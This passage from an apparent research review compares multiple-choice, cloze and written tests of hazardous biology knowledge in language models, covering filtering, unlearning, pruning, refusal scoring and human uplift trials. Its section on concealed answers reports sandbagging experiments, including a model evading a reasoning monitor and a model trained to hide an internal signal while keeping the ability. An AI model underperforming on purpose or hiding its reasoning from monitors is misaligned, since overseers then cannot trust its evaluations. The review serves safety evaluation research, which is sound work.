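O'Brien and colleagues made a second version for cloze scoring. They removed 197 questions that make no sense unless the options appear together, leaving 1,076. Models scored much lower on this version. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model, scored 72% on the original questions, 65% on the robust ones and 46% on the cloze version.

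### Filtered and suppressed models

The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens of text. For the strictest filter, the researchers removed every document that contained at least two of 6,178 specialist terms, which was 8% to 9% of the documents. In milder versions, a second program reviewed those documents and let many of them back in. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge. Their results on hazardous knowledge depended on the format:

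| Model | Robust multiple choice | Cloze version |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Unfiltered model | 43% | 36% |
| Four filtered models | 34% to 37% | 24% to 27% |

The filtered models scored close to chance on the cloze version but kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance on multiple choice. They may have known almost nothing about the subject but still used leftover clues, or general biology, to rule out some options. Or the filter may have missed some relevant text, and the models learned enough from it to choose an answer but not enough to affect their cloze scores. The cloze version is the less sensitive test at this level, since even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on it, compared with 18 on multiple choice.

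O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models scored lower because the filter had removed examples of multiple-choice questions. They gave one filtered model and the unfiltered model extra practice on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, with weapons-related material removed. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them remained. In another experiment, they added documents containing deliberately false biology to the training text of filtered models. The models' scores often rose, even though false documents should not teach correct facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the questions. The rise supports the explanation that clues in the questions account for part of the filtered models' scores, though it doesn't rule out some remaining knowledge.

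They also tested *circuit breaking*, a way of suppressing a subject in a finished model. It trains the model so that hazardous text produces scrambled internal activity, while its activity on ordinary text stays the same. Applied to the unfiltered model, circuit breaking gave slightly lower multiple-choice scores than filtering did, but slightly higher cloze scores. A developer using only multiple-choice scores to choose between the two safeguards would therefore pick circuit breaking, while one using only cloze scores would pick filtering. One possible reason for the difference is that the four options contain hazardous terms, which could trigger more scrambling than a question with a single candidate answer.

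The suppressed models had the lower multiple-choice scores, but they soon recovered their ability to answer when the researchers trained them further, even on text unrelated to biology. That text could not have taught them the answers, so they must still have had the knowledge. The filtered models did not improve after training on the unrelated text, and they resisted far more training on relevant biology than earlier safeguards had. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, circuit breaking had made the information inaccessible, while filtering had largely kept it from becoming available.

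The cloze scores gave the right order in this case, but cloze scoring ranks supplied answers, and in Chandak and colleagues' mathematics experiment it was almost unrelated to what a model could write. A model at chance on the cloze version has no general tendency to prefer the right answers to the distractors, so it would probably do badly if it had to write them, though this is an inference from one format to another.

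Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, did include a written test, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They filtered individual medical words and phrases out of the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two medical multiple-choice exams, and cloze scoring showed a similar loss. The models also answered common health questions in their own words. A judge model rated their answers as ten times less correct, and four times less relevant and coherent, than those of a model trained on unfiltered data, so part of the loss in correctness reflects a general difficulty in writing about medicine. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on ordinary instructions.

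All three formats therefore agreed when filtering had removed most of a subject. This gives some reason to trust low scores from models that never learned the material. The formats are more likely to disagree when someone has tried to remove material that a model had already learned.

### Answers supplied in the prompt

Filtering limits only what a model can supply from memory. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The models answered the questions without the abstract ("closed-book") and with it ("open-book").

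The filtered models did well on the open-book version, where they could use hazardous information from the prompt that they had not learned in training. Circuit breaking was more effective here, because models with it often failed even when the prompt contained the answer. None of the safeguards withstood the open-book test combined with further training.

A low closed-book score therefore can't rule out misuse of a model that has a search tool or a user who supplies documents. However, the experiment only required the model to find answers in abstracts, which is basic reading comprehension, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with access to the search tool could use it without the model. The questions did not test whether a filtered model could combine several documents or apply them to a practical problem, which would help a misuser more.

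The open-book result also suggests a use for filtering in models that a company keeps on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the company could give all users a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive research only for trusted users.

### Whether unlearning erases knowledge or hides it

The usual target for unlearning is a WMDP score of 25%, based on the assumption that the questions draw on the texts supplied with WMDP for this purpose. *SHRED* (2026), which presents another unlearning method, tested this assumption by searching those texts for the longer words in each correct answer. At least one such word appeared for 93% of the biology answers but only 46% of the cybersecurity answers, and many of the matches were coincidental. A method could remove all the knowledge in the texts from a model and still leave its score well above 25%, because the model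 had learned some answers elsewhere. A method that reaches 25% may also have removed knowledge that the texts did not contain.

Models with similar multiple-choice scores after unlearning can differ widely in their written answers. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct and compared its multiple-choice answers on WMDP with its written responses. A second model graded each written response by judging whether the reference answer followed from it. The original model's responses passed 70% of the time. Two of the methods, NPO and Li and colleagues' RMU, lowered multiple-choice accuracy to 28% and 27%, which is close to chance. The NPO model's written responses passed 2% of the time and the RMU model's 16%. The pass rate was 38% for a third method, ELM, which trains a model to respond as a novice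 would. Two other graders, one of them GPT-4o mini, ranked these methods in the same order.

NPO looks like the most thorough of the three, but part of its low score came from damage to the model's writing. In one example, the model just repeated a meaningless string. Fan and colleagues found that NPO had made all four answer letters improbable, instead of just changing their order, and that gibberish had become more probable than the letters. The NPO model also scored 46% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 60% for the RMU model. A failed written answer is therefore no better evidence of erasure than a wrong choice, unless the model can still write well about other subjects.

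The written test may also have been easier than a test of recall. In Fan and colleagues' example, the original model's written response starts with the letter of the correct option, which suggests that the options were still in the prompt. If so, the test measured whether a model could write out its choice, and the models might have passed less often if they had been given only the question.

In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) asked whether unlearning removes a claim or only the answers to particular questions about it. They used harmless claims from computer science papers, such as the claim that training a multilingual program on English job titles makes it worse at handling job titles in other languages. They wrote two sets of questions about the same claims, used one set for unlearning, and tested the model on both.

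With one common method, the share of exactly correct answers on the first set fell from 94% to 58%. On the reworded set it went from 89% to 88%. The error rates also varied widely by format:

| Format | Errors on questions used for unlearning | Errors on reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | 67% | 0% |
| Judging an assertion and a reason for it | 51% | 18% |
| Filling in a blank | 39% | 17% |
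| Multiple choice | 15% | 7% |

An evaluator who used only the original true-or-false questions would think that the model had lost most of the claims, while one who used only the reworded questions would think that it had lost none. The 67% figure is a sign that the model had not forgotten, because a model that knew nothing about a statement would be wrong about half the time. This model was wrong more often than that, so it must have learned to reverse its answers to those questions. More generally, a score well below chance on a selected-response test is evidence that a model can still tell right answers from wrong ones.

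The table does not compare recognition with recall, because the sample fill-in questions offer two phrases to choose from. Paul and colleagues also wrote 50 open questions about the claims, and found that unlearning made the target answers less probable. They measured those probabilities directly and did not grade what the model wrote. In some runs with a different model, Llama 3 8B, forgetting extended to the reworded questions, but the model also did worse on other material. In one of these runs, its score on a general-knowledge exam dropped from 65% to 47%.

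Indirect questions can also bring out knowledge that direct questions miss. A direct question might be where Oasis played its first gig, and an indirect one might be which city is home to the club where Oasis played its first gig. To answer the second, the model has to use the first fact without stating it. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that direct questions recovered unlearned facts to a substantial degree. Questions that needed several steps succeeded more often for five unlearning methods and most of the models tested. The paper's explanation is that unlearning blocks the usual route to a fact but leaves related knowledge intact, and the model can reconstruct the fact from it. An average score can also hide remaining knowledge. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) broke down cybersecurity knowledge by concept and found that a model whose overall accuracy suggested successful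 unlearning was still proficient in some areas.

How a model that has truly forgotten something should respond is a matter of definition. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) argues that such a model should decline to answer and should assign all the options equal probability, whereas a model that confidently gives a wrong answer may only be hiding the right one. The paper's method trains a model to spread its probability evenly over the options of multiple-choice questions about a person. The model then refused more than 90% of open-ended questions about that person, which is encouraging because the effect carried over from one format to another. But a refusal doesn't prove ignorance. The even spread of probabilities, which the paper treats as a sign of forgetting, is also less convincing as independent evidence because the method trains the model to produce it.

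These experiments suggest that current unlearning methods often hide much of the knowledge they are supposed to remove. Neither test format reliably detects this. Multiple-choice scores can fall because a method has disrupted how the model chooses among letters, and scores on written answers can fall because the model has learned to refuse or can no longer write. A low score is therefore weak evidence that an unlearned model has lost the knowledge.

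### Pruned models

Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run. One way is *pruning*, which sets some of the model's parameters to zero. Unlike unlearning, pruning doesn't target a particular subject, so it shows how each test format responds to general damage. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) pruned half of the eight billion parameters in Qwen3-8B, an open model. They tested it in nine languages on non-hazardous reference questions, such as when the Azores were discovered. They used many languages because pruning hurts performance much more in some than in others, which gave them plenty of errors to study.

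Wen and colleagues compared a model's answers to the same questions before and after pruning, using only questions that the original model had answered correctly both in its own words and by multiple choice. They counted how many of these answers became recognition-only, meaning that the pruned model still gave the right option the highest probability but no longer wrote the answer. The share was 12% in English, 34% in Russian, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. Few answers were lost in both formats. Two other models, Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini, showed the same pattern.

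For the recognition-only answers, the correct first token had a median rank of 3.5 among roughly 152,000 tokens, but greedy decoding picks only the top-ranked token. For questions that the original model had already failed, the median rank was 17. Sampling more widely recovered many of the answers. Pruning cut accuracy under greedy decoding from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with a right answer somewhere in ten samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Someone who drew ten samples and could recognize the right answer would therefore lose almost nothing.

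Wen and colleagues also found that a list of options helps by showing the right answer, rather than by showing what kind of answer the question calls for. Written answers were correct 47% of the time without a list, 42% with a list of distractors alone, and 76% when the list included the right answer.

They conclude that pruning demotes answers instead of erasing them, but their experiment is weaker evidence about stored knowledge than this conclusion suggests. Each prompt included a passage on the subject, so the model could usually find the answer there instead of retrieving it from its parameters. The passage probably also made the multiple-choice test easy, because the distractors were answers to other questions and a model could often do well by choosing the option that appeared in the passage. Distractors with similar spelling made little difference to the results, but they also came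 from other questions.

Grading may account for some of the failures too. When asked about the Azores, the original model wrote "Around 1427", which matched the reference answer. The pruned model got no credit for "the 15th century", which is less precise but consistent with the reference. Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced the accuracy lost to pruning from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1 in Arabic. The example may have helped the model produce the answer, or only shown it what form the answer should take.

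The experiment shows that damage can reduce a model's ability to write an answer more than its ability to choose one, even when the questions and supporting text are the same. A developer who tests a compressed model by multiple choice may therefore see little change in the score while the model becomes less useful to someone who asks it directly. The pattern depended on model size. In the smaller Qwen3 models, pruning reduced multiple-choice accuracy at least as much as written accuracy. Only the versions with 8 and 14 billion parameters clearly kept their multiple-choice accuracy while getting worse at writing answers.

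## How frontier models score on hazard tests in different formats

Much of the evidence so far comes from small open models, which researchers can retrain, prune or examine internally. It is harder to find out whether the most capable models also choose answers better than they produce them. Developers and outside testers give these models both selected-response and generative tests of hazardous knowledge, but the tests cover different subjects, and the models refuse some of the questions.

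### What the tests require

The *Virology Capabilities Test* (VCT) is a multiple-response exam, mostly about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, built it from questions that 68 virologists drew from their own work. Other experts reviewed every question, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, according to its paper *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. It kept 322 of more than 500 submitted questions, and 221 of those include an image. SecureBio left out material it judged excessively hazardous. The remaining methods are standard, so the test does not measure how dangerous an answer is.

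Each question describes a situation and lists four to ten statements. A harmless equivalent would show a photograph of a dense, gummy loaf, explain how the baker made it, and list six statements about what went wrong. A response earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one, so guessing rarely works.

Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise. This score is low partly because scoring is all-or-nothing. If each question requires six independent judgments, a test-taker who gets 78% of them right scores about 22%, and one who gets 91% right scores about 56%. Individual experts also often disagreed with the answer key, which records the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio found that models consistently disagreed with the key on a few questions too.

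*ProtocolQA* began as a multiple-choice test from FutureHouse, an organization that develops AI for science. Each question gives a common published laboratory procedure with a serious error inserted, describes the failed result and asks for a fix. In a bread recipe, such an error might be dissolving the yeast in boiling water. OpenAI converted 108 of the questions to short-answer format by removing the options. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model for biology research, describes the written version as harder and more realistic. Written answers are also harder to grade, since a sensible fix may not be the intended one.

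*TroubleshootingBench* was designed as a written test. Scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 procedures they had used, changing several steps in any that came from a publication. They wrote three questions about each procedure, with subtler errors than ProtocolQA's. Because the procedures are not online, a model can't answer by recalling the original text and spotting the altered line.

SecureBio's *World Class Biology* has 96 free-response questions on knowledge that only a few specialists have. Graders use a rubric that lists what an answer must and must not contain. For a question about why bread goes stale, an answer might have to mention changes in the starch and not give drying as the only cause.

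All three written tests measure cued recall, not free recall, because each question describes a particular problem.

### Scores in late 2026

OpenAI compares its models with the 80th percentile of the experts who took each test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) give these results, with refusals by GPT-6 Astra counted as wrong:

| Test | Format | Expert threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol, July | GPT-6 Astra, September |
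|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Select every true statement | 31% | 55.5% | 55.8% |
| ProtocolQA | Short written answer | 54% | 43.5% | 41.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short written answer | 36.4% | 48.0% | 48.4% |

SecureBio runs its own tests on models before their release:

| Model | VCT | World Class Biology |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, version tested in April | 52.0% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | about 68% |
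| GPT-6 Astra | 57.8% | 61.6% |

In April, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 did better on the VCT than every human expert who had taken it. It also did better on World Class Biology than every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. In 2025 the leading model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8% on the VCT and outperformed 94% of the virologists.

The first two rows overstate the improvement in World Class Biology. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card gives GPT-5.5 a score of 59.7%, not 53.2%, perhaps because SecureBio's April figure came from an earlier version of the model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* therefore puts the improvement at about nine points. Scores for two versions or test runs of one model can differ by six points, so small gaps between formats may not mean much.

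GPT-6 Astra then scored higher on the selected-response test and lower on the written one. This could mean that it recognizes more answers but produces fewer. However, the two tests have different questions, so it could equally be better at virology and worse at the specialties in World Class Biology. Subject and format are also hard to separate in the results for OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-5.5. After extra training in biology, it matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every biological and chemical risk test in its system card except the multiple-response virology test. OpenAI explains this exception by the test's subject rather than its format, since the extra training did not include virology.

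In the first table, ProtocolQA was easier than TroubleshootingBench for the experts, as expected from its grosser errors and better-known procedures, but harder for both models. GPT-6 Astra scored 41% on its 108 questions, with a standard error of about five points, so the gap from the experts' 54% is probably not due to chance alone. The models may have trouble naming a fix without answer choices, although they exceeded the expert threshold on TroubleshootingBench, which requires the same skill. Strict grading of reasonable alternatives could also explain the gap. A score on the original multiple-choice version would help to settle this, but neither system card gives one.

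Newer models have produced similar results. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no step change in biological capability. OpenAI thinks TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturation, the point at which a test stops distinguishing between models, even though GPT-6 Astra got fewer than half of the answers right. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on it, which OpenAI thought might be noise. Some of the remaining questions may have disputed answers or depend on details missing from the text.

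OpenAI still uses ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench and the virology test, which its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists among its evaluations, but it has also begun trying other kinds. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so no one can look up the answers. The model gives a probability instead of choosing from a list of options or writing an explanation.

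### The same questions with and without options

To isolate the effect of format, a tester has to ask the same questions in both formats. The most direct comparison on hazard-related material comes from RAND, a US research organization. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 61 questions about which software suits a biological task, such as designing a protein. The models included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three open models from China. Each model answered every question three times with a list of 53 programs and three times without it.

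Thirty-two of the questions described a function the software should perform. Six of the seven models scored above 80% on these with the list of 53 options, and all seven scored marginally lower without it. Guessing contributed little to the scores with the list, because a random choice would be right about 2% of the time, or somewhat more often when several programs would do. A single model's score of 80% on 32 questions has a standard error of about seven points, so a small difference between formats could be chance. The agreement among all seven models makes a real advantage from the list more likely, though their results are not fully independent because they all answered the same questions.

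Three features of the experiment probably made the gap smaller than it would be in a test of memory. First, the models could search the web in both formats, and a search for suitable software returns the names of candidates, which makes an open question close to a multiple-choice one. Second, the written test had more right answers, because graders accepted answers that were not among the 53 programs if experts considered them suitable and specific enough. Third, the models only had to name a program, and a model that can do that might still be unable to explain a procedure.

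The 53 options gave less help than four would have. The list contained names without descriptions, and a model could not find the answer by ruling out just three alternatives.

The other 29 questions placed the choice of software in a realistic scenario with a particular organism, protein and goal. Every model did worse on these than on the plain questions, and the drop was larger than the difference between formats. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly every question also did noticeably worse. However, Lee and colleagues wrote a separate set of questions instead of adding scenarios to the plain ones, so the new set may just have been harder. The result fits the idea that applying a fact to a goal is harder for models than stating it, but it can't show how much difficulty the scenario itself added.

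In another part of the study, the models had to run two biological design programs, with prompts that gave increasing amounts of detail. If the models had been failing to retrieve stored knowledge, more detail should have acted as a cue and improved the results, but it did not do so reliably. Extra information generally helped on a task involving a harmless fluorescent protein, but on a similar task with a different protein, many models seemed to do worse as the prompts grew. Lee and colleagues think the added details had little to do with the models' mistakes, which were often errors in handling data. Tulving and Pearlstone's category names worked because they supplied what the students lacked, which a longer prompt does not necessarily do. Lee and colleagues suggest that even a user who knows a lot of biology may be unable to predict which details will help.

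### Refusals and refusal correction

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many companies also run separate filters that block them. Either can make a model fail a question that it could have answered. Testers have three common ways to handle this. Let *c* be the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and *r* the share that it refuses:

- Counting refusals as wrong gives a score of *c*.
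- Leaving refusals out gives *c* / (1 − *r*), which SecureBio calls the refusal-corrected score.
- Counting refusals as right gives *c* + *r*, which OpenAI uses as a cautious upper limit.

OpenAI reports the first and third of these scores for GPT-6 Astra. If every refusal originally scored zero, the difference between them is the share of questions refused, and the second score can be calculated from it. The table also includes a private test of 60 four-option questions that OpenAI made with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The questions cover hands-on knowledge at every stage of making a biological weapon. The threshold is the score a group of experts would get if their most common answer to each question counted as the group's answer.

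| Test | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out (calculated) | Refusals right | Expert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, written | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |
| Gryphon, four options | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |

The choice of method changes the conclusion only on the four-option Gryphon test, where GPT-6 Astra apparently refused about 27% of the questions, compared with 4% on ProtocolQA. In the first column, GPT-6 Astra scores 22 points higher on Gryphon than on ProtocolQA. With refusals left out, the difference is 43 points. Refusals can therefore greatly affect a comparison between formats, though neither figure measures the effect of the answer options, because the tests also differ in subject.

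Format can also change how refusals affect the score. Multiple-choice scoring can't record a refusal. In a written test, a model may refuse openly or give a general answer that avoids the sensitive details. A grader may mistake that general answer for partial knowledge. A cautious model could therefore seem much worse at recall than at recognition even when it knows the answers.

Refusal-corrected scores leave out the questions a model refused, which assumes that it would have done equally well on them. That is often doubtful, because models don't refuse at random. Suppose a test has 60 ordinary questions, of which a model can answer 80%, and 40 specialized ones, of which it can answer 30%. If it refuses all the specialized questions, its refusal-corrected score is 80%, although it would score 60% if it answered everything. If it instead refused the questions it knew best, its corrected score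 would be too low.

SecureBio ran into this problem with its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, modelled on the VCT. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused almost nothing. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 had higher refusal-corrected scores, but GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the test and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%. If a model refuses 90% of a test, its true score could lie anywhere in a range 90 points wide, so we can learn very little about Claude Opus 4 from the ranking.

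Counting refusals as correct protects against underestimating a model's abilities but can overestimate them, since a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI notes that GPT-6 Astra refused more than earlier models on some tests, and attributes very large jumps in its adjusted scores mostly to safety training rather than new abilities.

All three methods treat a refusal as an empty answer, but a response that includes a refusal may still contain part of the solution. When SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 longer tasks with software tools, the model sometimes wrote that it could not help and then supplied part of the solution. On one task, every run included such a statement, yet many of the responses still met many of the success criteria.

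The most direct remedy is to test a *helpful-only* model, a version without filters or learned refusals, which SecureBio calls "railfree". OpenAI reports results from helpful-only models for its most advanced biological tests, but SecureBio's VCT and World Class Biology scores for GPT-6 Astra come from a version that could still refuse. A helpful-only model does not always score higher. On two tests of predicting experimental results, a helpful-only model scored lower than the ordinary GPT-6 Astra on one (0.35 against 0.40) and higher on the other (0.45 against 0.42).

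A model's refusal rate reflects its safeguards more than its knowledge. SecureBio tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared an underlying model. On one SecureBio task, an early variant without the developer's filters rarely refused, while an updated variant refused every time.

### Reading an answer that a model conceals

A refusal is visible, but a model could also give a wrong answer on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A test score alone would not distinguish this from ignorance. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on 400 questions from WMDP, and its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a program that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had missed on purpose. The same program had caught nearly all such questions for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment shows that the model can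 hide answers when told to, but is not evidence that it does so unprompted.

In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) looked for concealed answers in a model's internal activity. The method comes from the Concealed Information Test, in which an investigator shows a suspect a true detail of a crime, such as the stolen object, among plausible decoys. A stronger physical reaction to the true detail suggests that the suspect recognizes it.

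For a language model, the true detail is the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Dingeto records the model's internal activity at the last token of each option as a long list of numbers, or vector, x. The first step is to take questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, and average the difference between the right option and the distractors:

w = average of (x for the right option − mean x for the distractors)

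The vector w is the direction in which activity tends to shift when the model reads an option that it treats as correct. For a new question, each option's score is x · w, where x is the model's activity at the end of that option. The score is larger the further x lies in the direction of w, and the highest-scoring option counts as the one the model recognizes. If a model had instructions to hide where Oasis first played, "the Boardwalk" might still score higher than the other clubs' names.

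Dingeto told eight open models from five families to answer contrary to what they knew. The method identified the concealed answer 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When the models did not know the answer, it picked the right option only 28% to 40% of the time. It also worked, with 93% accuracy, on a model that other researchers had trained to answer properly only after a password. Adding the vector w to a model's activity at a wrong option made the model choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random vectors. The models therefore seem to use this signal when they answer.

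Unlearning produced a different result. Dingeto applied RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, to Google's Gemma 2 9B. Accuracy fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never known. Dingeto concludes that the test can distinguish a model that refuses to answer from one that lacks the knowledge.

The second half of this claim calls for caution because RMU disrupts the same internal activity that the method reads, so the signal could vanish while some of the knowledge survives. Circuit breaking also disrupts internal activity, yet the signal remained readable, at 90%, in a model that used it. But Dingeto accepts that a little further training can bring back some unlearned knowledge. The absence of a signal shows that a model does not currently recognize the answer, but not that the knowledge is beyond recovery. It also doesn't show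 whether a developer removed the knowledge or the model never had it.

Another limit is that the method measures recognition, so a positive result does not mean that the model could have written the answer. The method also needs a list of candidate answers. For open questions, Dingeto built this list from the model's own sampled answers. On trivia questions, the method then chose the right candidate 71% of the time, compared with 42% by chance, but that test used only one model and short factual answers.

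The method is also worse at detecting concealment than at finding hidden answers. To detect concealment, an auditor must distinguish hidden answers from honest mistakes without knowing which answer is right. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.72 for one model that Dingeto had trained to sandbag, while a detector that used only the model's outputs scored 0.65. The auditor also needs access to the model's internals and to an earlier, unaltered version of it. When Dingeto trained a model to suppress the signal, the method did no better on the answers it hid than on questions whose answers it did not know, and the model kept its hidden ability. All eight models were much smaller than GPT-6 Astra, and nobody outside OpenAI could run the test on Astra without the company's help.

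### How much of the gap remains

The strongest models can do more than recognize answers. On World Class Biology, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote acceptable answers to 62% to 68% of the questions they did not refuse. The questions were hard even for experts, and every expert who took the test scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are evidence against the view that high scores on multiple-choice hazard exams reflect only clues in the options.

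Removing the answer options probably lowers a model's score by a few points when the model can reason and search the web and the answer is a short name. Lee and colleagues tested these conditions, which resemble how many people use these models. The drop is likely to be larger without search, judging by the results of Calderon and colleagues and of Chandak and colleagues, though both groups tested older models and neither used hazardous material.

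The size of the gap for longer answers, such as a complete procedure, cannot be determined from the published scores. The VCT and World Class Biology differ in subject and scoring as well as format, and their results change by several points from one model version to the next. SecureBio designed the VCT so that test-takers can answer its questions with or without the statements. Running it both ways on a helpful-only model, with search turned off, would measure the gap directly.

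## What people can do with a model's knowledge

Exams such as the VCT test a model alone, on questions that experts have written. Someone trying to misuse a model has to write the questions and decide which replies to act on, so the same model can help one person much more than another. Researchers run trials with people to measure *uplift*, which is how much more people can do with a model than with other resources, usually an internet search.

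### Who supplies the cues and who checks the answers

Suppose a bicycle's new chain slips whenever the rider pedals hard. An experienced mechanic might ask a model whether worn sprockets could be the cause, and the model only has to recognize that this is the right answer. A less certain mechanic might ask what makes a new chain slip. The model then needs cued recall, but the mechanic can still discard any suggestion that doesn't fit the bicycle. A beginner may only be able to say that the bicycle isn't working properly. The model then has to bring up worn sprockets unprompted and explain how to check for them. It also has to be right, because the beginner can't tell a correct explanation from a plausible wrong one.

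A novice needs more from a model than an expert does. This doesn't settle who gains more, because an expert who already suspects the right answer has less to gain from hearing it. An early trial of GPT-4, which OpenAI reported in January 2024, is weak evidence that experts gain more. It tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Compared with internet access alone, adding access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but these gains were not statistically significant.

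Conversation can make up for some of what a novice lacks. The beginner can ask what might be wrong with the bicycle, and the model might list the chain, the sprockets and the gear cable. This first request is close to free recall. The beginner can then ask about each part by name, which is a request for cued recall using cues the model supplied. But if a model behaves like Tulving and Pearlstone's students, who could miss whole categories, a part missing from its first list may never come up.

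A search tool can also supply cues. A repair manual lists the usual causes of a slipping chain, and a model can use text in its prompt that it never learned, as O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test showed for hazardous material. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a task in which models with search tools had to fetch DNA sequences from an online database. The easy version gave the models the database's reference codes, while the hard version gave only a general goal, so the models had to work out which sequences they needed and where to find them. By late 2025 models could do both, so search had made up for what they couldn't recall. They still struggled to assemble the sequences into a finished design, and sometimes joined them in the wrong order.

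More cues are not always better, since extra detail in the prompt did not reliably help the models that RAND tested.

### Errors over a long procedure

Most practical projects have many steps, and a mistake at any one of them can ruin the result. Developing a roll of film by hand might take ten steps. If a person has a probability p of getting each step right, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of a good negative is p¹⁰. That is about 35% for someone with 90% accuracy per step and about 0.6% for someone with 60% accuracy. The first person would score one and a half times as high as the second on an exam about the steps, but is about 58 times as likely to end up with a good negative.

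Feedback changes these figures a great deal. Suppose that a person notices a share d of their mistakes in time to repeat the step once. The chance of getting a step right becomes

p + (1 − p) × d × p

and the chance of completing all ten steps is that number to the tenth power:

| Accuracy per step | No correction | Notices half of mistakes | Notices every mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 57% | 90% |
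| 60% | 0.6% | 4% | 17% |

Being able to recognize a mistake therefore helps a lot, even for someone with poor instructions. Experts are more likely to notice mistakes, though some steps give clear feedback to anyone. Feedback helps much less when it comes late. A photographer who learns of a mistake only when the film comes out blank has to start again, and with 60% accuracy per step would need about 115 full attempts for an even chance of one success.

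Neither assumption in the calculation is quite realistic. People who do well at one step tend to do well at others, which raises the share who finish. In the extreme case, the same 60% of people would get every step right and finish, and the rest would get none right. Repeating a step helps only if something changes between attempts. If a model gives the same wrong advice each time, a user who notices the failure still needs another source.

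### Planning trials

In the cheapest trials, people write a plan and experts grade it. Early trials of this kind found little uplift. RAND assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some with a 2023 language model and some without, and the difference in the quality of their plans was well within what chance could produce.

Anthropic got a different result with newer models. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison group had the internet, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The groups with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. Claude's score on the VCT had risen over the previous year from below the experts' average to well above it, so test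 scores and planning scores improved together.

However, the groups were small. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, says that they had eight to ten people and that the consultancy Deloitte did the grading. The scale is also hard to interpret. Ho and Berg point out that the internet-only group's baseline was 25% and that Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times the baseline. That threshold would be 125%, which is impossible to reach unless scores can exceed 100%.

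A planning trial comes close to testing a model's free recall, because a participant can give the model the whole assignment and copy its reply. The trial shows much less about whether the participant could follow the plan.

Amazon ran a far larger trial on a model it had not yet released. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 527 non-experts, most of whom had taken a relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the subject. The participants wrote plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario. One group used only a search engine, and another had the model from the start. A third group used a search engine on the first day, then revised its plans with the model on the second. At least four experts graded each plan without knowing whether its writer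 had used the model.

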